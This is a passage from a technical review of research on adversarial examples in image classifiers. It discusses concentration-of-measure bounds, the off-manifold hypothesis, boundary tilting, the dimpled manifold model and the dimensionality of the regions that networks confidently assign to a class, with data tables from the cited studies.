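| Prediction change | the classifier's label for the original input | Fawzi and colleagues |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original input | Shafahi and colleagues |

The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Researchers usually assume both for photographs, but the theorems do not guarantee that the true label stays the same. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples of any size. Under the other two, it has them wherever two classes are close together. If a class fills half of the cube and the classifier is perfect, most images are within a distance of 1 of the boundary, but crossing it changes the true label.

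The theorems for the cube and for smooth generators hold for every classifier, so they also hold for the true labelling if it assigns a class to every possible input. Under their assumptions, most images must be a short distance from an image whose true class is different. If small perturbations never change the true class of a photograph, the assumptions cannot all hold for photographs. Fawzi and colleagues likewise argue that if human vision resists small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables.

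### How the bound empties

A little structure in the data is enough to make the cube bound useless. Suppose that the images of one class have 784 pixels, as MNIST digits do, and that each pixel can take any value in the darker half of its range, independently of the others. The class is spread evenly over a fraction 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube's volume, so U is 2⁷⁸⁴. The bound stays below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until ε is about 9.3 with the published exponent or 13.1 with the corrected one. For comparison, two random points in the cube are only about 11.4 apart.

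A robust classifier for such data is easy to find. If a second class uses only the brighter half of each pixel's range, a classifier can separate the two classes by comparing the average brightness with ½, and a typical image has to move a distance of about 7 before its label changes. However, these images look like static, and real digits have far more structure.

If the images lie exactly on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the cube, the class has zero volume and no finite U exists. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the set some volume and makes U finite. But for a manifold with about twenty dimensions and noise too faint to matter, U would still be enormous. They also consider a classifier that may answer "don't know" for most of the cube. The theorem need not apply to such a classifier, but an attacker can still make it useless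 by pushing images into that region.

### Dimension or complexity?

Networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for MNIST, and a common explanation is that large images have more dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the MNIST digits without adding information. They replaced each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which turned the 28 by 28 images (784 dimensions) into images of 56 by 56 (3,136 dimensions) and 112 by 112 (12,544 dimensions).

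They proved that enlarging the images this way doesn't change the best achievable robustness relative to image size. If each pixel becomes a b by b block, any perturbation of the original image can be copied to the larger one, where it is b times as long. A classifier for the original digits can also handle the enlarged ones by averaging each block, which makes any perturbation at least b times shorter. Since the images also become b times as long, the extra pixels give an attacker no relative advantage.

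With standard training, the networks for larger digits were nevertheless much easier to fool. Adversarial training made robustness grow as the theorem predicts, and each doubling of the image's side length doubled the perturbation needed to fool the network. The standard networks were therefore more vulnerable on larger digits because of how they were trained, since a more robust classifier was possible at every size.

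Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56 by 56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in CIFAR-10 than in enlarged digits, so the classes are more spread out and U should be lower.

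The comparison is good evidence that the number of dimensions alone does not determine robustness. It is weaker evidence that U is the cause, because nobody measured U for either dataset and the datasets also differ in how hard they are to classify. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained MNIST networks are close to the theoretical limit on robustness, and that CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable partly because its limit is lower. Testing this requires estimating the limits.

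### How concentrated are real images?

Gilmer and colleagues' search for a half-space far from most MNIST digits was an early estimate of this kind. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a general method that looks for a set containing at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, with as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach of it. If such a set exists, concentration cannot force a classifier with a 5% error rate to be vulnerable on more images than the set and those within reach of it.

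For L∞ perturbations, they cover the densest clusters of training images with high-dimensional boxes and take everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then count the test images in this set and those that an allowed perturbation could move into it. They prove that the estimate converges to the true limit as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, if the search finds the best boxes. The search may miss the best boxes in practice, so the true limit could allow even more robustness than they report.

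In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans showed that it does. They search only among half-spaces, choosing directions in which the images vary a lot compared with how far an attacker can push them. For example, a change of 8/255 per value alters a photograph's average brightness by at most 8/255, so an attacker can move a photograph into the darkest 5% only if it is already almost that dark. On artificial Gaussian data for which the right answer is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%, while the earlier method found no useful set.

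The table compares both kinds of set with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The last column includes the errors themselves.

| Images and L∞ limit | Error set | Error rate | Share of images within reach of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Half-space, Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 1.75% |
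| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space, Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |

The half-space shows that the 2019 MNIST network was further from the limit than it seemed. The gap is also large for L2 perturbations. For perturbations of up to 1.5 on MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that contains 1.08% of the digits and has only 2.12% within that distance, while the best network at the time had a 1% error rate and failed on 20% of digits under attack. More recent networks are still well short of the limit, and the most robust one in Bunzel's survey fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

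Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing networks' vulnerability on these benchmarks. This conclusion seems right for the error-region definition. Their figures are less informative about the corrupted-instance limit that Shafahi and colleagues had in mind, which also depends on how close images of different classes are to each other.

A harder objection is that perhaps no training method can produce a classifier with such errors. To build one from the half-space, you would have to know the right label of every image and then deliberately mislabel those in the half-space. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The error set that expands most slowly is a half-space at the outer edge of one cluster, as far as possible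 from the other class. Any sensible classifier labels that region correctly and makes its mistakes between the clusters.

Zhang and Evans therefore restrict the search to sets of images whose labels are uncertain. For CIFAR-10, they use a dataset in which many people labelled each test image. An image's uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If an image's official label is "cat", and 70% of people chose "cat" and 30% chose "dog", its uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. Images that leading networks misclassify have much higher uncertainty than random images. When Zhang and Evans require the error set to be about as uncertain as those misclassified images, the estimated limit on robustness is much lower.

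This is a more realistic limit for classifiers that make the same kinds of mistakes as current ones. But they based the required uncertainty on current networks, so the result does not limit a future classifier that makes different mistakes. In practice, the result also suggests letting the classifier abstain on ambiguous images.

### Data that allow a robust classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They call a distribution "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability fits into a tiny volume. This is almost the opposite of what the word means in the earlier theorems, where a distribution is concentrated if every sizeable set is close to nearly all of the probability.

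They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. They then prove that if a classifier resists perturbations of length ε on all but a share δ of inputs, at least a share 1 − δ of some class lies in a set whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a safe input must be more than ε from the surface of its region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and ε is 0.1, nearly all images of the class have to fit into about 10⁻³⁶ of the ball's volume.

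Two classes could occupy the same small-volume set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of inputs under perturbations of length up to ε. After removing the overlaps, this classifier assigns every point within ε of a class's set to that class.

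They give an example on the sphere for which the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. One class occupies a small cap that extends 0.1 from a point P, and its inputs are equally likely to be at any distance from P up to 0.1. This makes the density infinite at P, so V is infinite. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A boundary at the edge of the cap makes no errors, and only a tenth of the inputs in the cap are within 0.01 of it. In 500 dimensions, moving the boundary out to 0.5 from P would protect the whole cap and misclassify almost none of the other class, because practically all of that class is about 1.57 from P.

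The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which give useful guarantees only when the density is fairly flat. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) supports the same conclusion using images generated from ℓ latent variables, for which the most accurate possible classifier is known. In the examples shown, the L2 perturbation needed to fool that classifier was 22.6 with one latent variable, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. As the number of input dimensions grew relative to ℓ, the additional errors caused by a perturbation of fixed length fell to zero.

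Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated in their sense, because people can recognise photographs. This is plausible, but their theorem does not provide a general way to find the robust classifier. They construct one for data near a few low-dimensional flat subspaces. On MNIST, their classifier can certify some perturbations that randomised smoothing cannot, although smoothing does better on others.

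### What exists and what an attacker can find

The impossibility theorems also leave open whether an attacker can easily find the adversarial examples they prove exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when the input's coordinates are independent, an attacker can find them in time polynomial in the number of dimensions. This result does not cover photographs, because their pixels are far from independent.

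Huang (2026) builds a general framework around the same distinction in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*. Each point of the data manifold has an "escape energy", the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it across the decision boundary. The share of points vulnerable to perturbations of size δ is the probability that a point's escape energy is at most δ, and the theory describes how this share can grow with δ. A separate part of the theory deals with whether a particular attack reaches the boundary, given the information available to it along its path.

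Huang measures probability on the manifold itself, which avoids the infinite density that makes the cube bound vacuous. The framework also explains why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, as with the defences that only disrupted the gradients. But it counts any crossing of the decision boundary as an escape, whether or not the true label changes there. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic and leaves the statistical details to studies of concrete problems, so it does not establish how robust a classifier of photographs could be.

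## Do adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold?

A network's training loss depends only on its scores at the training images, which all lie on or near the data manifold. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples exist because training does not control how the scores change in the thousands of directions that lead away from the manifold. Errors off the manifold would not raise the error rate, because real images never occur there. Such errors could therefore lie close to every real image however accurate the classifier is, and the theorems that link error rate to distance would not apply to them.

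### A boundary that is free to tilt

Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. The linear score f = x + ty classifies every point correctly for any value of t, because y is always zero, so no test on real data could distinguish a classifier with t = 0 from one with t = 10. If t is 0, the decision boundary is vertical and each point is 1 away from it. If t is 10, the boundary is almost parallel to the axis, and the distance falls to 1/√(1 + t²), or about 0.1. The shortest path across the boundary is then almost vertical, which takes the point off the line where the data lie.

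Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this mechanism to replace Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. They objected that adding pixels increases the shift a perturbation causes in a linear score, but also increases the score. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which are about the same relative to the L2 length of the images.

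They also devised a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker has to turn the right half from black to at least mid-grey, a change that people also notice. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

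Tanay and Griffin measure a classifier's tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors, called the deviation angle, is 84° in the example with t = 10. As this angle approaches 90°, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to the data. The classifier can stay accurate if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. If y had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the example, t = 10 would add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to scores of about 1 and −1.

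In their experiments, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) controlled the tilt. With a strong penalty, the classifier was close to the nearest-centroid one, and with a weak penalty it tilted to fit peculiarities of the training images. Such overfitting does not seem to explain adversarial examples in deep networks, since Jetley and colleagues found that the most vulnerable directions also help classify new images. But a boundary can tilt without overfitting, as in the example, where t has no effect on accuracy.

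Curved boundaries are even less constrained. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites Anders and colleagues' 2020 theorem that a function whose values are fixed on a manifold can have almost any slope perpendicular to it. Two networks could therefore agree on every possible photograph and react quite differently to a perturbation that leaves the manifold. The theorem shows only that such functions exist, and training may favour some of them over others. In the 2026 paper's experiments, the off-manifold slopes of trained networks were far from arbitrary.

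### Counting the ways off the manifold

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attribute the vulnerability to codimension, the difference in dimension between the input space and the data manifold. To withstand every perturbation up to length ε, a model must classify correctly throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has only two, so filling it takes far more data than covering the manifold.

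One of their datasets, PLANES, consists of two flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. Each square has a grid of 225 training points, and no part of it is more than 1 unit from a training point. Adversarial training with ε = 1 aims to make the network classify every point correctly within a ball of radius 1 around each training point. In 500 dimensions, by their formula, these balls fill less than 1% of the tube, the region within 1 unit of the squares. That figure overstates the problem for small perturbations, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is close to its outer surface. At a height of 0.5 above a square, the balls cover about 96% of the positions.

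In the experiment, adversarial training still left errors at distances below 1, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped but did not remove them. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the original 450 points withstood the attacks. A perturbation perpendicular to one square moves the input away from all the training points on that square by similar amounts, so the nearest training point still has the right label until the input has moved much of the way to the other square.

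This remedy depends on covering the manifold densely, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension. The same kind of grid on a 20-dimensional flat of the same width would need about 10³³ points. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy under perturbations that were designed for Mądry and colleagues' network and reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. However, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it.

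Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained ordinary networks on CIRCLES, two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, while increasing the number of unused dimensions in the surrounding space. Robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose. They then measured how many attacks pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The last column of the table gives the share of uniformly random directions that would do so, calculated from the geometry.

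| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

When the space has only a few more dimensions than the data manifold, adversarial perturbations clearly tend to point off it. With 500 extra dimensions, however, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the circle, so the angle is no longer evidence that the network treats off-manifold directions differently. Photographs have a codimension in the thousands, and most of the evidence from real images has the same problem.

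### Does the boundary cling to the images?

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel) proposes an explanation of how training brings the decision boundary so close to the images. If the images are points on a flat horizontal surface and the boundary starts above it, the images of one class are on the wrong side, and each training step pushes the boundary down towards them. In this "clinging" phase, the boundary quickly settles along the whole surface of images. In the slower "dimpling" phase that follows, it forms shallow dimples that take it below the images of one class and above those of the other.

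The dimples can be shallow because the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, so a small vertical step is enough to take an image through its dimple to the wrong side. Reaching the other class horizontally, by turning the picture into a different object, would take a much longer step.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when they trained small networks on data from a line in a plane or a flat surface in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. This distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, although it was already small at the start.

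They also compared attacks on and off the manifold. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They then made small changes to each image's code to find the directions along the manifold at that image. They ran PGD without restriction, with only the off-manifold part of each step, and with only the on-manifold part. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example.

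| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The off-manifold attacks succeed at almost the same distance as unrestricted ones, and the on-manifold attacks need perturbations roughly four to six times as long. But the on-manifold attacks can use only a small share of the dimensions: 16 of 784 for MNIST, 128 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 of 150,528 for ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues found that an attacker confined to a random subspace of m out of n dimensions needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long. The last column uses this formula. Manifold directions are harder to attack than random ones only on CIFAR-10.

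Measuring the angle directly leads to the same objection. Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each unrestricted perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part, and treated a ratio above the value for random noise as a sign that the network favours off-manifold directions. The ratio was 3.68 for MNIST (7.0 for random noise), 5.59 for CIFAR-10 (4.9) and 5.5 for ImageNet (6.5), so attacks on MNIST and ImageNet were less perpendicular to the manifold than random noise. They suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already handle it. The figures confirm that most of an adversarial perturbation points off the manifold, but a decision boundary with no particular relation to the images would produce much the same result.

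The appearance of the perturbations is better evidence that on-manifold and off-manifold directions differ. On-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 recoloured a plane and reshaped its wings so that it looked more like a bird, while off-manifold attacks added faint noise around the object. Under the model, adversarial training should also deepen the dimples, which would lengthen the off-manifold route and leave the on-manifold one about the same. More of the best perturbation would then lie along the manifold and resemble the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already reported that adversarial examples move closer to the manifold as the attack used in training gets stronger, and conjectured that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt.

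### A dataset with a known manifold

For a firmer test, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. It contains 1.12 million images, each 28 by 28 pixels, of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Each letter is randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90° in either direction. The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so an attack can compute how the classifier's loss changes with a letter's angle or size, just as PGD does with pixel values.

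They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces, classified as male or female). No formula exists for these manifolds, so they trained an autoencoder for each class to generate images.

An ordinary attack could change any pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stutz and colleagues measured how far the resulting adversarial examples were from the FONTS manifold by searching for the closest picture that the drawing program could produce with the same letter and typeface. The closest picture was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold almost at right angles. They found a similar result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold more roughly, using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

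The objection from random directions applies here too. A letter in a given typeface can vary in six ways, and a random perturbation of 784 pixels would have more than 99% of its length perpendicular to all six. But there is also a reason to expect adversarial perturbations of a well-trained network to be perpendicular to the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argue in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that if the loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image, it does not change along the manifold. The gradient then has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows it must leave the manifold. This holds only approximately, because the loss rises somewhere on the manifold if the network makes errors there.

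Stutz and colleagues searched for those errors by changing the generator's input values instead of changing the pixels directly. On FONTS, the attack rotated or stretched a letter until the network misclassified it. On the learned manifolds, it removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Each generator produces only one class, so the true label should stay the same. These on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually involved larger pixel changes.

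Stutz and colleagues then varied the networks' accuracy by training them on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated pictures were less like real errors. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, mistakes on possible new inputs that an attacker has searched for.

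The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with test error, except in networks with adversarial training. This stability could partly be a ceiling effect, because in tests with another architecture the success rate was almost 100% whatever the accuracy, leaving little room to detect a difference. However, the average size of the perturbation needed for a successful attack, which has no such ceiling, led to the same conclusion on CelebA.

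The two kinds of adversarial example also affect training differently. Training on on-manifold examples made networks more accurate, especially when they had few training images. The benefit shrank on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST with learned generators, but returned when the attack used simple rotations and shifts instead. Training on ordinary adversarial examples reduced accuracy on FONTS for a given number of images, but matched the accuracy of standard training with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Stutz and colleagues attribute the need for extra data to the additional task of learning to resist noise patterns that never occur in real images. This suggests that limited data causes some of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, though FONTS images are far simpler than photographs.

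### Why the spheres gave a different answer

Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves, but their main attack returned each point to its sphere after every step, so it could find only on-manifold errors. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict the hypothesis that adversarial examples leave the manifold. Ordinary attacks on images can change any pixel, and they find the closest error, whether on or off the manifold. Both kinds of error exist for spheres and for images. On the spheres, too, errors were closer when the search could leave the surface. But the only direction off a sphere is also the direction that separates the classes, so any accurate classifier must have a decision boundary somewhere along it.

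Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also stress that Gilmer and colleagues' 500-dimensional spheres were far too large to sample densely, so the networks could make errors on the manifold. But with the densely sampled circles and planes, adversarial examples remained even when the network classified the whole manifold correctly.

The theorem about error rates therefore applies to only part of the problem. It limits how far inputs can be from on-manifold errors, which became rarer as accuracy increased in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary attacks on image classifiers mostly find off-manifold errors, which have little to do with the error rate on real data. But the off-manifold hypothesis cannot be the full explanation either, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because on-manifold adversarial examples exist.

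### How far to trust a learned manifold

FONTS is the only one of these image datasets whose manifold is exactly known. For the others, "on-manifold" means on a surface that another network has learned, and the gap between that surface and the true manifold may be larger than an adversarial perturbation. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed images with average L2 errors of 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The ImageNet error is 260 times the average unrestricted perturbation. The paper also gives mean squared errors, which imply distances about a tenth as large or less, but even these distances exceed the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

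Shamir and colleagues avoid part of the problem by taking only the directions from the learned surface and applying them at the original image. Those directions can still be wrong, especially if the surface has the wrong number of dimensions. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder used 128 dimensions for just two classes, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated 13 to 26 for the whole dataset. Their on-manifold attacks may therefore include many directions that lead off the true manifold.

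Image generators can also leave out pictures that really occur. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their generated adversarial examples are not always on the true manifold, and they show some malformed letters. Their finding that the success of on-manifold attacks tracks test error is most reliable on FONTS. The weaker results on clothing and faces could reflect either the data or the generators.

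### Why training leaves these directions sensitive

The freedom to tilt does not explain why networks use it, since an untilted boundary would fit the data equally well. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found one cause in the random weights with which training begins. They consider data that lie exactly in a flat subspace and a network whose score is

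N(x) = Σ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

where training changes the weight vectors wᵢ and leaves the uᵢ fixed. Each training step adds multiples of training images to wᵢ. Since those images lie in the subspace, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it never changes from its random starting value. It has no effect on real data, but it responds as soon as a perturbation leaves the subspace.

Melamed and colleagues combine these leftover parts into a single direction that can change the label of any input. The length required is at most proportional to

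N(x) × (m/k) × √(d/ℓ)

where m is the number of units, k is the number of active units that push towards the other class, d is the input dimension and ℓ is the number of dimensions outside the subspace. If m/k and d/ℓ stay roughly constant, the length depends only on the score. Typical images get longer in proportion to √d, so the perturbation becomes relatively smaller in higher dimensions.

The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this limits the network to about eight units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their method, and they found the same effect in experiments with larger and deeper networks. In a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights increased the distance to off-subspace errors and hardly changed the distance within the subspace. A penalty on large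 weights also helps in theory, because it shrinks the leftover parts at every step. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to curved manifolds.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability would disappear if training continued until it converged. The weights keep growing in the directions of the training data, so the weights in other directions, which stay fixed, eventually become negligible by comparison. They accept that real training stops earlier, but argue for a different main cause. In their model, the data form clusters, each with its own small random offset from a shared subspace. The network learns these offsets along with the main signal, so it remains sensitive to changes off the subspace even after training converges.

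They prove that the L∞ perturbation needed in these directions tends to zero as the gap between the input dimension and the data's own dimension grows. This is partly because a perturbation of fixed L2 length changes each pixel less when there are more pixels. In the theorem, off-subspace perturbations are no shorter in L2 length than on-subspace ones. The model also departs from the original hypothesis in an important way, because the offsets differ between clusters and so help to predict the label. The data therefore constrain the vulnerable directions, if only slightly.

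Haldar and colleagues tested how the gap between the dimension of the pixel space and the data's own dimension affects vulnerability. They added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds dimensions but no information. Networks became easier to fool as the border widened, until the effect levelled off. The team also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The networks for larger pictures were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks, although accuracy was 99% at each size and estimates of the data's own dimension from one method stayed between about 21 and 23.

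A robust classifier is still possible after either change, since a network could ignore the border or average out the extra pixels. The added vulnerability must therefore come from how the networks were built and trained, as with Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found the same trend across many image datasets and architectures, but did not determine whether it comes mainly from the data's geometry or from the networks.

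Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap, because the perturbed images fill a region with as many dimensions as the input space. That may be too optimistic, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate that a finite set of perturbed images can leave most of the region empty.

Leftover random weights have difficulty explaining why attacks transfer between networks, because networks that start from different weights should then have unrelated adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that the off-manifold parts of a perturbation are specific to one network and fail on others, and tries to improve transfer by suppressing them with operations such as resizing. If that assumption is right, the adversarial examples that networks share depend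 more on the structure of the data than on directions that training did not constrain. Small differences between classes, like the offsets in Haldar and colleagues' model, could also produce shared adversarial examples, since every network trained on the same data could learn them.

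## How large is the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class?

Explanations based on the data manifold concern how a network behaves near real images, while Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole input space. They argue that networks confidently assign so much of this space to each class that every image is close to images assigned to every class.

A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. If this set has thousands of dimensions for "cat", while the photographs people would call cats have about twenty, and if volume grows exponentially with dimension, then the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do. This mismatch, called "exponential misalignment", has been proposed as the origin of adversarial examples.

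### Measuring the region by climbing from noise

To find images in the region, they start from random noise, with each colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then take gradient steps much as PGD does, but to raise the probability of the chosen class, and with no limit except that values stay between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 90%. They estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways.

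The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 3 for three equal eigenvalues and 1 when only one eigenvalue is non-zero. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, because the samples vary in three directions but mostly in one of them.

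*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimate. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-closest sample by the distance to the closest. If the samples are spread evenly in d dimensions, this ratio exceeds t for a fraction t⁻ᵈ of samples. The second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for 83% of samples in two dimensions, but for only 15% in twenty. In high dimensions the estimate is too low unless there are exponentially many samples, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

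| Model and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio: photographs | Participation ratio: model | Two-neighbour estimate: photographs | Two-neighbour estimate: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
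| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so its region for a text is the set of images that score above a threshold. The region for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

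### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Two random points in the unit cube differ by 1/6 in squared distance per coordinate, so the D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute (D − d)/6. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, a random point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius R counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

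(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For CIFAR-10 images and a region of 20 dimensions, this gives about 509, almost as much as the 512 between two random points.

For a region with all 3,072 dimensions, the paper gives a value of about 50. The region's semi-axes are drawn uniformly between 6 and 30, so R is 19.3 and the formula gives 11. This is too low because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Finding the closest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, so the paper's value is right for the model.

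A squared distance of 52 is a distance of 7.2, which is still far too large for an adversarial example. Shamir and colleagues changed the label on CIFAR-10 images with an average distance of only 0.30. The model shows how distance can fall as dimension rises, but it does not explain why such small perturbations change the labels real networks assign.

Distance in the model also depends on the ellipsoid's size. Halving every axis leaves the dimension at 3,072 but raises the squared distance to at least 169.

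Outside the model, a region can have a high dimension and still be far away. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if its average colour value is above 0.6. Random noise averages almost exactly 0.5, so a noise image has to move about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, to become "bright". Samples found by climbing from noise would still vary in nearly all 3,072 dimensions. An attack limited to 8/255 per value could not reach the region from a typical noise image, because it can raise the average by only 0.03.

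### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, the regions of more robust networks should have fewer dimensions and lie further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and both held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. The average squared distance travelled from noise rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trends.

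The samples also changed in the more robust networks, where climbing from noise produced a recognisable animal for a few classes. The table lists the examples the paper features.

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | none | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
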